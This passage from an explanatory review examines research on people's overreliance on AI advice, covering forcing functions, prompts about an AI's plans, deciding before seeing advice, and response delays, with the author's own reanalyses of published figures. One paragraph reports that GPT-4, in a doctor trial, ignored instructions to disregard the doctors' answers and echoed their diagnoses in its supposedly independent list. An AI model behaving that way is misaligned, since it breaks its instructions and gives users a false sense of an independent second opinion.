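The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which worked best. They gave people an opportunity to think about the meal, but didn't require them to give a reason or check that they had thought about it.

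The sample may also have been unusually willing to use that opportunity. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed data from 199. They removed 49 people who had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. A forcing function is least likely to work on users who click through without looking, and a designer can't remove those users from a real product.

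### What happened when the advice was right

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with simple explanations (0.56) and forcing designs (0.57). If people did much better on wrong advice but hardly better overall, they probably did worse on right advice. Since a quarter of the scored questions had wrong advice, the averages for simple explanations imply:

0.56 = (0.25 × 0.08) + (0.75 × accuracy on right advice)

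Accuracy on right advice was therefore about 0.72. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives about 0.67.

This is an approximate calculation from rounded averages that come from separate statistical models, and Buçinca and colleagues did not report a test of it. The drop of five percentage points has a standard error of very roughly four points, so there may have been no loss. The figures for the whole decision fall by a similar amount, from about 0.46 to 0.41, but they come from the same people and add little independent support.

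If the loss is real, it still seems too small for general distrust to explain the whole result. Imagine that the forcing designs had simply made people ignore the AI on some of the questions and do as well on those as people without it. To raise accuracy on wrong advice from 0.08 to 0.27, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of the questions. Ignoring right advice that often would have cut accuracy there from 0.72 to about 0.57, well below the estimated 0.67. People therefore seem to have resisted the AI more often when it was wrong, which is an improvement in discrimination. (The margins of error are wide here too, and chance could account for the difference.)

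The experiment supports forcing functions more strongly than the unchanged overall accuracy suggests, but less strongly than the fall in overreliance suggests. People did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, and these changes roughly cancelled out because this AI was wrong a quarter of the time. With a more accurate AI, the same changes would lower overall accuracy. Even with the forcing designs, people did worse than the AI alone, which correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals.

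### Why people may dislike what helps them

After each set of questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like to use the system frequently. Those who liked it more tended to do worse when the AI's advice was wrong, as did those who trusted the AI more. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because the interfaces that best protect people from wrong advice are the ones people like least.

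The average ratings only weakly support that conclusion. People rated the forcing designs lower than the simple explanations for preference (3.62 against 3.78) and trust (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not more mentally demanding.

Causation could also run the other way, with spotting errors leading to low ratings. Someone who catches the AI making a mistake has a good reason to like it less, whereas someone who follows the same wrong advice may never find out. Low ratings would then be weak evidence about the interface.

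Participants who found the task more difficult were better at identifying the source of carbohydrates when the AI's advice was wrong, but worse when it was right. This correlation also fits a simple difference in how much people used the AI. People who worked things out for themselves would avoid the AI's mistakes, miss some of its help and find the task harder.

A designer who picks among these interfaces by asking people which they like could easily choose one that leaves them likely to accept wrong advice. Choosing the least popular one would be no safer, because a low rating isn't evidence that people reason well when using it.

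### Unequal benefits and the need for cognition

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, not how good they are at it. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with a four-item questionnaire and split their participants at the median. As before, the figures for right advice are calculated from the reported averages.

| | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
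|---|---|---|
| **Higher need for cognition** | | |
| Wrong advice: carbohydrate source correct | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Wrong advice: whole decision correct | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Right advice: carbohydrate source correct (calculated) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| **Lower need for cognition** | | |
| Wrong advice: carbohydrate source correct | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Wrong advice: whole decision correct | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Right advice: carbohydrate source correct (calculated) | 0.57 | 0.50 |

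Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people with a higher and a lower need for cognition. The evidence comes mainly from the whole decision, where only the higher group improved significantly when the advice was wrong. Both groups improved significantly at finding the source of carbohydrates, by 21 and 17 points. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other also don't establish that the gains differ, which would take a direct comparison.

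Based on the calculated figures, people with a lower need for cognition may also have lost more when the advice was right, seven points compared with about four for people with a higher need. But the standard errors are larger than the drops, so it would take a bigger experiment to tell whether this difference is real.

People with a higher need for cognition were not more resistant to wrong advice to begin with. With simple explanations, they followed it 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people with a lower need for cognition. The lower group gained little from disagreeing with the AI, because they chose a different wrong answer on 38% of these questions, compared with 16% for the higher group. Disagreeing with the AI is a poor measure of careful thinking when a person can disagree by picking another wrong answer.

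The group that gained more from the forcing designs also liked them less. Its average trust rating fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and its average preference rating from 3.75 to 3.44, both significant drops. Ratings among people with a lower need for cognition did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that these people might benefit from stricter forcing functions and still accept them, but they did not test stricter designs.

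Later work gives some support to the idea that need for cognition matters. In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan paid people to find and correct an algorithm's biased predictions. This reduced bias without reducing accuracy, and in a second experiment it worked better for people with a higher need for cognition. Li and Fan used an incentive rather than a forcing function, but both rely on people's willingness to examine the advice. IE University's *The Student Brain in the Age of Generative AI* describes a 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave, who found that people with a lower need for cognition, and people who trusted AI more, were more likely to defer to it without fully evaluating its output.

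Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to generalise because experts making critical decisions also use mental shortcuts. But the team tested only one low-stakes task, which used photographs of meals, and the gains may not carry over to harder judgments, where users can't check the answer by looking again.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many current AI tools produce a whole document or program instead of a single answer, and often show the user a plan first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on such plans. Users had to answer a question about the AI's reasoning before they could continue, which required more of them than the 2021 designs did.

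The researchers recruited 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States for an online experiment in July and August 2025. Each participant reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had used GPT-4o to prepare a plan and a draft for each task. They planted one error in three of the plans (a flawed step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps) and made sure the matching drafts followed the flawed plans.

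Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready the output was for use, and then went through one of four conditions:

- The assumptions prompt asked them to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in it. They could choose from a list or write their own answer.
- The what-if prompt asked them which step was most critical, and what would happen if that step failed or changed.
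- A third group answered both prompts.
- The control group only clicked a "Proceed" button.

They then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting output with a planted error as overreliance and rejecting sound output as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference (p = .008), but neither prompt differed significantly from the control condition. The results are therefore a reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the what-if prompt, which may even have increased overreliance, but they don't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

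The p-value also makes the result look more certain than it is. The reported effect size implies that the test treated 285 responses as independent, but they came from 95 people who each judged three flawed plans. Someone who misses one error may well be more likely to miss another.

Underreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest in the control group, though no difference was significant. This is mildly reassuring, since a prompt that only made people suspicious should have increased underreliance. However, this was a weak test for side effects when the AI's output is good, because only two of the tasks had sound plans, and one of those was a warm-up in which the AI turned a 22-word note into a short library notice.

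### A regression that points the other way

Ghosh and colleagues also measured accuracy, the share of cases in which people correctly judged whether the output was flawed or sound. In the raw data, accuracy was highest with the assumptions prompt, followed by both prompts together, the control condition and the what-if prompt. The assumptions prompt was significantly better than the what-if prompt (p = .04), but again not significantly better than the control.

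The paper's appendix contains a regression that adjusts for the task, for participants' traits and for the fact that each person gave several answers. Its estimates put the conditions in exactly the opposite order:

| | Adjusted accuracy as printed | 100% minus that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions prompt | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 52% | 48% |
| What-if prompt | 58% | 42% |

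Ghosh and colleagues describe the regression as consistent with the raw results. It would be if they had coded the outcome in reverse, so that the model predicted inaccuracy rather than accuracy. The last column of the table shows the accuracy figures under that coding, which fall in the same order as the raw results.

In the raw data, people were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, but in the regression they appear more accurate on them. Reversed coding would explain this too. But this is an inference from the published numbers, and the appendix defines the outcome as a correct answer.

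In the regression as printed, the assumptions prompt cut the odds of an accurate judgment to less than half of the control group's (an odds ratio of 0.45, p = .002). If the coding is reversed, the prompt more than doubled the odds, which would be better evidence for it than anything in the main results. The appendix also gives p = .33 for the same comparison after a correction for multiple tests, a much larger change than such a correction would normally make. Until someone checks the original data, the regression can't support a claim that the prompt helped or hurt accuracy.

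### What the prompts made people think about

According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if prompt more helpful even though the assumptions prompt worked better, but the two prompts did not differ significantly in perceived helpfulness. The group that answered both prompts is a better example of a mismatch between how useful a forcing function feels and what it does. They found the prompts significantly more helpful than people who answered only one did, but their overreliance was not significantly lower than any other group's.

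The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and the control condition. Six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the what-if prompt. One participant had skimmed a draft and wasn't sure how to begin checking it. After reading the assumptions prompt, this participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that the source material didn't contain. The prompt helped the participant turn a vague impression into a specific objection, which is what a forcing function should do.

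However, two people said that the assumptions prompt was annoying or added nothing, and another said that the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process". The researchers had designed the assumptions prompt to make people analyse an argument and the what-if prompt to make them test a hypothesis, but in the main experiment the prompts may not have had these effects. When participants described how the prompts had affected their thinking, signs of hypothesis testing were most common in the assumptions group and signs of argument analysis were most common in the what-if group, although the difference was not significant.

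People in the assumptions group changed their ratings of the output more often than the control group (p = .03), but the result was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for individual differences. The measure also counted changes for the worse, and Ghosh and colleagues caution that revising a judgment doesn't necessarily improve it.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

An interface can withhold some of the AI's reasons instead of asking a question, so the user has to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this approach, which they call partial explanations, in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). The app in the dinner example might recommend replacing the rice with cauliflower and give the carbohydrate content of both, but leave the user to judge whether the flavours are similar enough.

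Ghosh and colleagues discuss this work together with contrastive explanations, which show why the AI chose one option over a plausible alternative. They report that such explanations have reduced overreliance and in some cases helped people learn, without lowering task accuracy. They doubt the approach suits long documents and plans, where users already have a lot to read and further explanations could overload them.

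An interface can have a side effect even when accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy didn't fall in the meal experiment either, but people probably lost some of the benefit of correct advice. To find out whether partial explanations avoid this loss, researchers need to compare how often people accept correct advice when they see partial explanations and when they see full ones.

Partial explanations may cause a smaller loss than the implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested. The implicit answers left out the conclusion, and on the jar task people moved towards good advice much less often. A partial explanation leaves out some of the reasons but still gives the answer, so a user who can't fill the gap can still take the advice. However, giving the answer also makes it easier to skip the reasoning altogether.

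## Making people decide before they see the advice

An interface can stop users from copying an AI's answer by hiding it until they have given their own. The dermatology experiment with CORA used this approach, as did one of the forcing designs by Buçinca and colleagues.

If a doctor records her diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence that diagnosis. But she may then stick too closely to her own answer when she sees the AI's. Whether deciding first helps depends on which answer deserves more weight.

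### When a small adjustment is a mistake

Suppose a shopkeeper expects to sell 100 heaters next month. An AI forecasts 200, and she raises her estimate to 130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.3, which is about average in judge-advisor experiments.

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate she and the AI usually are. If their errors are unrelated, and neither of them consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weight is:

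best weight of advice = P² / (P² + A²)

P is the typical size of her errors and A is the typical size of the AI's (strictly, their standard deviations). For the heaters, this gives:

| AI's typical error compared with hers | Best weight of advice | Best final answer | Extra error from always moving 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.80 | 180 | 60% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 150 | 8% |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.31 | 131 | almost none |
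| Twice as large | 0.20 | 120 | 3% |

Her answer of 130 is almost ideal if the AI's errors are about one and a half times as large as hers. If the two are equally accurate, she is discounting the AI too much, but she loses little accuracy. She loses much more when the AI is much better than she is. If its errors are half the size of hers, she would do better to adopt its forecast than to move 30% of the way toward it.

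One month's sales can't show whether she was right to stop at 130, because any single forecast can be lucky. People with very different habits can also have the same average weight of 0.3. One person might keep her own number seven times out of ten and copy the AI's the other three times, while another always moves 30% of the way toward the AI's number. The first person is using the AI well if she copies it on the right three occasions.

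### Three reasons for keeping a first answer

The shopkeeper may have stopped at 130 because of egocentric discounting, commitment to a stated answer, or confirmation bias. The weight of advice is 0.3 in each case, so researchers need other observations to tell the three explanations apart.

In egocentric discounting, she gives extra weight to 100 because it is her own estimate. She knows her reasons for it but may know little about how the AI arrived at 200. This would happen even if she had never told anyone her estimate. Researchers could test for it by showing people their own earlier estimate and an equally accurate one from a stranger, and switching the labels for some of them. If egocentric discounting is at work, people will favour whichever number they believe is theirs.

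Commitment depends on having stated an answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research on sunk costs (the effort already spent on a decision) and on the discomfort of contradicting oneself. It also cites a finding by Kirkebøen and colleagues that people who reverse a decision regret the outcome more, even though the reversals improve results. To detect commitment, researchers could give everyone the same time to think alone but ask only half of them to enter an estimate. If the people who entered one end up further from the AI's answer, the difference is due to stating the estimate.

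Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe. The shopkeeper might accept a forecast of 110 without checking it, but search a forecast of 200 for faults. Researchers can test for this by comparing how people rate the same explanation when it supports their first answer and when it contradicts it. If they rate it as better reasoned when it agrees with them, they are judging it by its conclusion.

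Few experiments with AI advice separate the three. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people without medical training read short descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and then hear a scripted AI recommendation. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after contradiction.

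Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a sensible person would do much the same. She has no reason to change an answer when an adviser agrees with it, and agreement from a competent adviser should make her more confident. The researchers also didn't score the diagnoses for accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people changed their minds too rarely.

Asking people to answer first does not prevent errors when the AI makes the same mistake, and it may make those errors harder to correct if users take the AI's agreement as independent support. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong answer when the AI repeated their mistake, and these cases made up two-thirds of all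 errors.

Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), looked at disagreements of different sizes. They recruited people through South Korean universities to rate companies' credit, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. The further the AI's rating was from their own, the more likely people were to adjust, but their first estimates remained strong anchors. People depended less on their own estimate when they could also see the company's score from the previous year. A designer might therefore loosen the hold of a first answer by showing another relevant figure. (Last year's score is also real information, though, so people should give their own guess less weight when they have it.)

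### Veterinary radiologists and their first answers

Fogliato and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the order of human and AI judgment. They asked veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings each dog's X-rays showed. The AI gave a percentage for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or more.

Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. Another eight marked their findings first, then clicked a button to see the output, after which they could change their answers. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience and for earlier work labelling images for AI training.

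| | AI shown at once | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Would ask a colleague about a finding the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Called the AI useful (share of X-rays) | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

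The difference in overall agreement looks tiny because most of the 33 findings are absent from any given X-ray, and both groups usually agreed with the AI that they were absent. The AI's influence is clearer near the cutoff for flagging a finding. Radiologists who saw the AI's percentage at once marked the finding 48% of the time when the percentage was just above the cutoff (60% to 65%), but only 20% of the time when it was just below (55% to 59%). The evidence in the X-rays should be similar on both sides of the cutoff, so the flag itself seems to have influenced them.

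Among the radiologists who answered first, the difference was 15 points. They rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of those 15 points probably reflect real differences between the findings. That leaves about 13 points as an estimate of how much more the flags influenced the radiologists who saw them at once. This extra influence was mostly on less urgent findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups agreed with it in 67% and 65% of their answers.

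Answering first appears to have made the radiologists less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. The accuracy figures in the table correspond to a discrimination (d′) of about 2.1 and a threshold (c) of −0.7 for the radiologists who were shown the AI at once, and about 2.0 and −0.6 for those who answered first. The threshold was slightly higher in the group that answered first and discrimination was no better, but the groups were so small that chance could explain both accuracy differences.

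If those differences are real, the loss in accuracy outweighed the gain, because the AI was right on 94% of all findings. At that rate, a two-point drop in accuracy when the AI is right means about 1.9 fewer correct answers per hundred findings, while a four-point rise when it is wrong adds back about 0.2.

The result for second opinions is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. After each finding, the radiologists said whether they would consult a colleague in a real case. When they saw something the AI had not flagged, those who had answered before seeing its advice said yes about half as often as the others. For critical findings the gap was wider, at 9% versus 22%. But the margins of error are large, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. The effect is still worth checking for, because people who have already committed to an answer may stop seeing disagreement as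 a reason to ask for help.

The radiologists who answered first also thought less of the AI. They rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, although both groups spent about the same time on each X-ray. The gap between the groups in how often they called the AI useful grew from less than 10 points over the first five X-rays to 30 points over the last five.

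### Experiments where order mattered less

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. Fogliato and colleagues cite two, both with members of the public as participants. In Green and Chen (2019), recording a prediction before seeing the AI's prediction improved performance only marginally. Fogliato and colleagues' own experiment, from 2021, detected no anchoring and no difference in performance.

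The order of the advice and the person's own answer may matter more when people are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had 316 people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. People overrelied more when the advice came before their own answer, but only under time pressure. This fits Rastogi and colleagues' finding that people disagree with wrong predictions more often when they have longer to decide.

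Information from other people can also weaken the AI's influence if users see it first. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews swayed shoppers most when the summaries were negative and appeared before the reviews. When shoppers read the reviews first, the summary often didn't change their opinion. The reviews may have already given them most of the information in the summary, leaving little reason to change their minds.

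The influence of a first opinion also depends on its source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI had read first. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This could reflect better judgment or just greater suspicion of AI.

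### Trials with doctors, 2025 and 2026

The largest recent trial found little overall difference between seeing the AI's advice before deciding and seeing it after. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and either revised or kept their answers.

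The doctors who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%. The three-point difference was not significant (p = .22), but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference and could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (p = .026) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient.

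Many doctors changed their minds after committing to an answer. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 85 cases where they didn't already have full marks, and fell in 12 of all 146 cases. The veterinary radiologists changed their answers on only about 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI.

The interface may explain part of this contrast. The radiologists saw only flags and percentages, and had to go back through a long list of findings to change anything. Everett and colleagues' system showed the doctor's diagnoses beside its own, criticised each one and invited the doctor to discuss them. Nearly all the doctors in both groups enjoyed using it and said they would use it in their daily work, so having doctors answer first doesn't necessarily make an AI unpopular.

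In the trial, the doctor-first design also had a side effect on the AI's answers. The model received the doctor's answers with the case and did not always follow its instructions to disregard them. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases.

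A doctor may think she has received a second opinion when the AI has partly repeated her own. This also means the two groups got different advice, so the AI-first group's better decisions may have been due as much to GPT-4's behaviour as to the doctors'. A designer can avoid the problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the user's answer.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from answering first. Three groups of physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. One group got advice after making their own diagnosis, one had it from the start, and one got none. Physicians who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those who got no advice were the least accurate. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who had it from the start, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

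This is an improvement in discrimination, which the veterinary experiment did not show. The researchers attribute it to physicians working through the case more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasons. Thinking aloud may have helped, since physicians who have to talk through a case can't easily enter a careless first answer just to see the advice, as they could in ordinary use.

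Whether people use their first answer as a check or defend it may depend on the difficulty of the case. In *The Devil's Advocate*, a randomised crossover experiment, 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on difficult ones. The paper's explanation is that a contradiction from the AI threatens an expert's professional identity, especially a senior expert's. This resembles commitment, except that the doctor is also defending her standing.

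*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of the veterinary result on agreement. The study tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 cases of rare hormonal disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed PULSE's answers, while another three specialists and three trainees had PULSE from the start. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the doctors who answered first tended more to be right and wrong on the same cases as PULSE, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for those who had PULSE from the start.

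One possible reason is that these cases were very hard. Working alone, the junior specialists were right only about 35% of the time, compared with 57% for PULSE, so many may have had little confidence in their first answers. But the groups were tiny and contained different kinds of doctors, and the paper doesn't describe random assignment. The study shows that people who answer first can still adopt the AI's answer, but it can't show that answering first makes them more likely to do so.

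### Two weeks between the answers

In Rosbach and colleagues' 2026 experiment, pathology experts made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's predictions, so they had no recent answer to defend. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their earlier estimates still had a weight of 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the AI's predictions.

Some of the 0.55 weight may reflect experts reaching the same conclusion twice rather than anchoring on their first answer. An expert who had forgotten her first answer would probably give a similar one, because she has the same training and is looking at the same cells. An experiment that asks for both answers within a minute can't rule this out.

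The weight the model gives the AI has a similar problem. The AI's prediction and each expert's two estimates roughly follow the true share of tumour cells, so the model would give the AI some weight even if the experts had ignored it. A control group that estimated everything twice without AI would have shown how large that weight is, but the experiment didn't have one.

The same gap affects the automation bias figure. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 decisions (the reported rate of about 7%), an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side in line with a wrong prediction. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side in line with a correct prediction. Some of these changes would have happened without the AI, since people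 who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number.

By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results are possible because a change in an estimate, however small, can affect the choice of test only if it crosses the 25% line.

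### Whether people keep their answers because they know better

A radiologist may have good reasons to reject the AI's suggestion, such as noticing a shadow that the AI tends to misread or knowing that it performs badly on older dogs. If people keep their first answers for reasons like these, the answers they keep when they disagree with the AI should usually be right.

When the veterinary radiologists who answered first held out against the AI, they were wrong about two times in three. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. They were right on 90% of all findings, and the AI was right on 94%. Since a finding is either present or absent, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement. The AI must therefore have been right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%.

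An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled that X-ray earlier. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose X-rays on which those radiologists often disagreed, so some answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

People can have some sense of when they are right and still stick with their own answers too often, as the physicians who used CORA did. The physicians were more likely to keep a correct first answer than a wrong one. But when they kept an answer that CORA disagreed with and only one of the two was right, they were wrong 61 times out of 92, because CORA was right much more often.

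Huang and colleagues argue that doctors benefited from sticking with their initial diagnoses, because this protected correct diagnoses more often than it preserved wrong ones. But that would happen even if the doctors could not tell which of their diagnoses were correct. PULSE is more likely to agree with a correct diagnosis than with a wrong one, and people seldom abandon an answer that an adviser has just confirmed. To test whether the doctors could tell, researchers have to look only at the cases where PULSE disagreed with them.

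The pathologists had better reason to trust themselves, because only about half of the AI's predictions on their images were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors. Of the 67 decisions in which an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, 38 changed for the worse. Experts with more years in the field gave the AI's predictions less weight, and some of that reluctance was probably justified, given how uneven the predictions were.

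## Delays, extra clicks and frustration

Delays and extra clicks are simple to add, but their effects are hard to predict. A delay can give people time to think, make advice harder to get, or change how competent people think the AI is.

Suppose a clerk uses an AI to help check invoices for fraud, and a designer adds a 20-second wait. If the clerk can see the invoice while she waits, she may notice that the supplier's bank account has changed. If she knows what a suspicious invoice looks like, the extra time should help her reject wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

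If someone checking invoices for forgeries has to wait only when she asks for the AI's opinion, she will ask less often. She will probably skip the AI on invoices that look fine to her. Those may include the best forgeries, so how much the delay harms her work depends on how well she knows her own limits.

The wait may also change a user's opinion of the AI. Users who assume that a slow answer is a careful one will accept more of the AI's advice, so a delay meant to reduce their overreliance will increase it. Users who assume that the AI is struggling will accept less of its advice, whether or not it is right.

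In signal detection terms, time to think should improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad (d′), while a new opinion of the AI mainly shifts their threshold for accepting advice (c). Neither measure reflects whether delays or extra clicks deter people from viewing advice, because both are calculated only from advice that people have seen.

### More time and weaker anchoring

The main evidence that time helps comes from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the exam-prediction study discussed above. In its first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts such as past failures, absences and weekly study hours. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more, each with a prediction from a simple statistical model. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. In eight cases,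 the researchers had reversed a correct prediction from the model.

People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, disagreement stayed near 10% however long they had. General distrust would have raised both rates, so the extra time seems to have helped people catch errors.

These errors were unusually easy to catch, though. The model had originally drawn the right conclusion from the same facts, so the reversed prediction contradicted evidence that people had just learned to interpret. When a model makes its own mistake, the facts often mislead people too. Based on the reported accuracy, the model was also wrong on about seven of the other 28 cases, where more time did not visibly increase disagreement with the model.

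Ten seconds was also close to the minimum that people needed for the task. The experiment therefore shows that relieving time pressure helps, which fits Swaroop and colleagues' finding that people overrelied more on early advice when they were in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a delay for someone who has no deadline and could already have taken 25 seconds.

The second experiment, with 479 people, tested a way of dividing limited time among cases. One group got 25 seconds for cases where the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds where it was high. Another group had the same timing and also saw whether the confidence was low or high. Participants could see three facts that the researchers withheld from the model, so that people would have something to add.

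| | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the model was wrong and its confidence was low |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| 17.5 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time based on confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time based on confidence, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time did little by itself. When the model was wrong, people given 25 seconds were right on 61.8% of cases without seeing its prediction and 37.5% with it. Also showing the model's confidence recovered about a quarter of that loss. No group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so the confidence label alone may account for the whole improvement.

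The timing may have caused some underreliance. On high-confidence predictions, people whose time depended on confidence agreed with the model 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random timing. The first group had only 10 seconds for these cases, which should have made them agree more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long waits on the least confident predictions made the model look worse than it was. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, though they report that the effect was smaller when people could see why the timing varied.

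### Waiting as a price and as a signal

Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, studied waits that people could avoid. They gave 100 people, recruited online in Japan, 40 questions about the emotions on people's faces. Participants could answer each question themselves or leave it to a partner, which was supposedly an AI, a robot or a human. Before choosing, they learned how long the partner would take, which ranged from 1 to 20 seconds.

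People chose the partner less often and trusted it less the longer they had to wait. The pattern held, but was weaker, when 19 students did the task with a physical robot. The wait explained 7% of the variation in trust and 15% in reliance. Because the researchers analysed group averages, it would explain even less of the variation in one person's choices.

Nobody was answering as the partner, and participants never saw an answer. The wait was both the drawback of using the partner and almost the only clue to its ability. The fall in trust suggests that people treated the wait as a clue, though they might also have given low ratings because they were tired of waiting. The researchers removed 11 people from the online experiment because they never chose the partner and might not have taken the task seriously. Some of them may instead have been extreme cases of the side effect that designers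 would want to know about.

A longer wait can make a chatbot's replies seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a wait of about 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each reply. People who waited about 2 seconds rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for 9 seconds and 6.11 for 20. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of trust and workload, the number of prompts they sent or how often they copied the text.

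Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five people, all with 9-second waits, described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. They could see the task while they waited but had no answer to examine, whereas Rastogi and colleagues' participants could see the prediction throughout. If people think slow answers are more thoughtful, they may check them less. Tan and colleagues did not test this, since they did not include any deliberately wrong advice.

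Other studies found that delays lower people's opinion of a system. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made the agents seem less competent and people less willing to talk to them again. Efendić and colleagues found in 2020 that people judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and relied on them less. They attributed this to people seeing prediction as easy for an algorithm and so giving it no credit for taking longer. The effect of a delay may therefore depend on how hard users think the task is for a machine.

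*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarises that research and studies waiting outside the laboratory. It uses data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and can vote for the better answer. Because heavy demand sometimes slows a chatbot down regardless of the question, the researchers could estimate the effect of waiting in 324,029 conversations.

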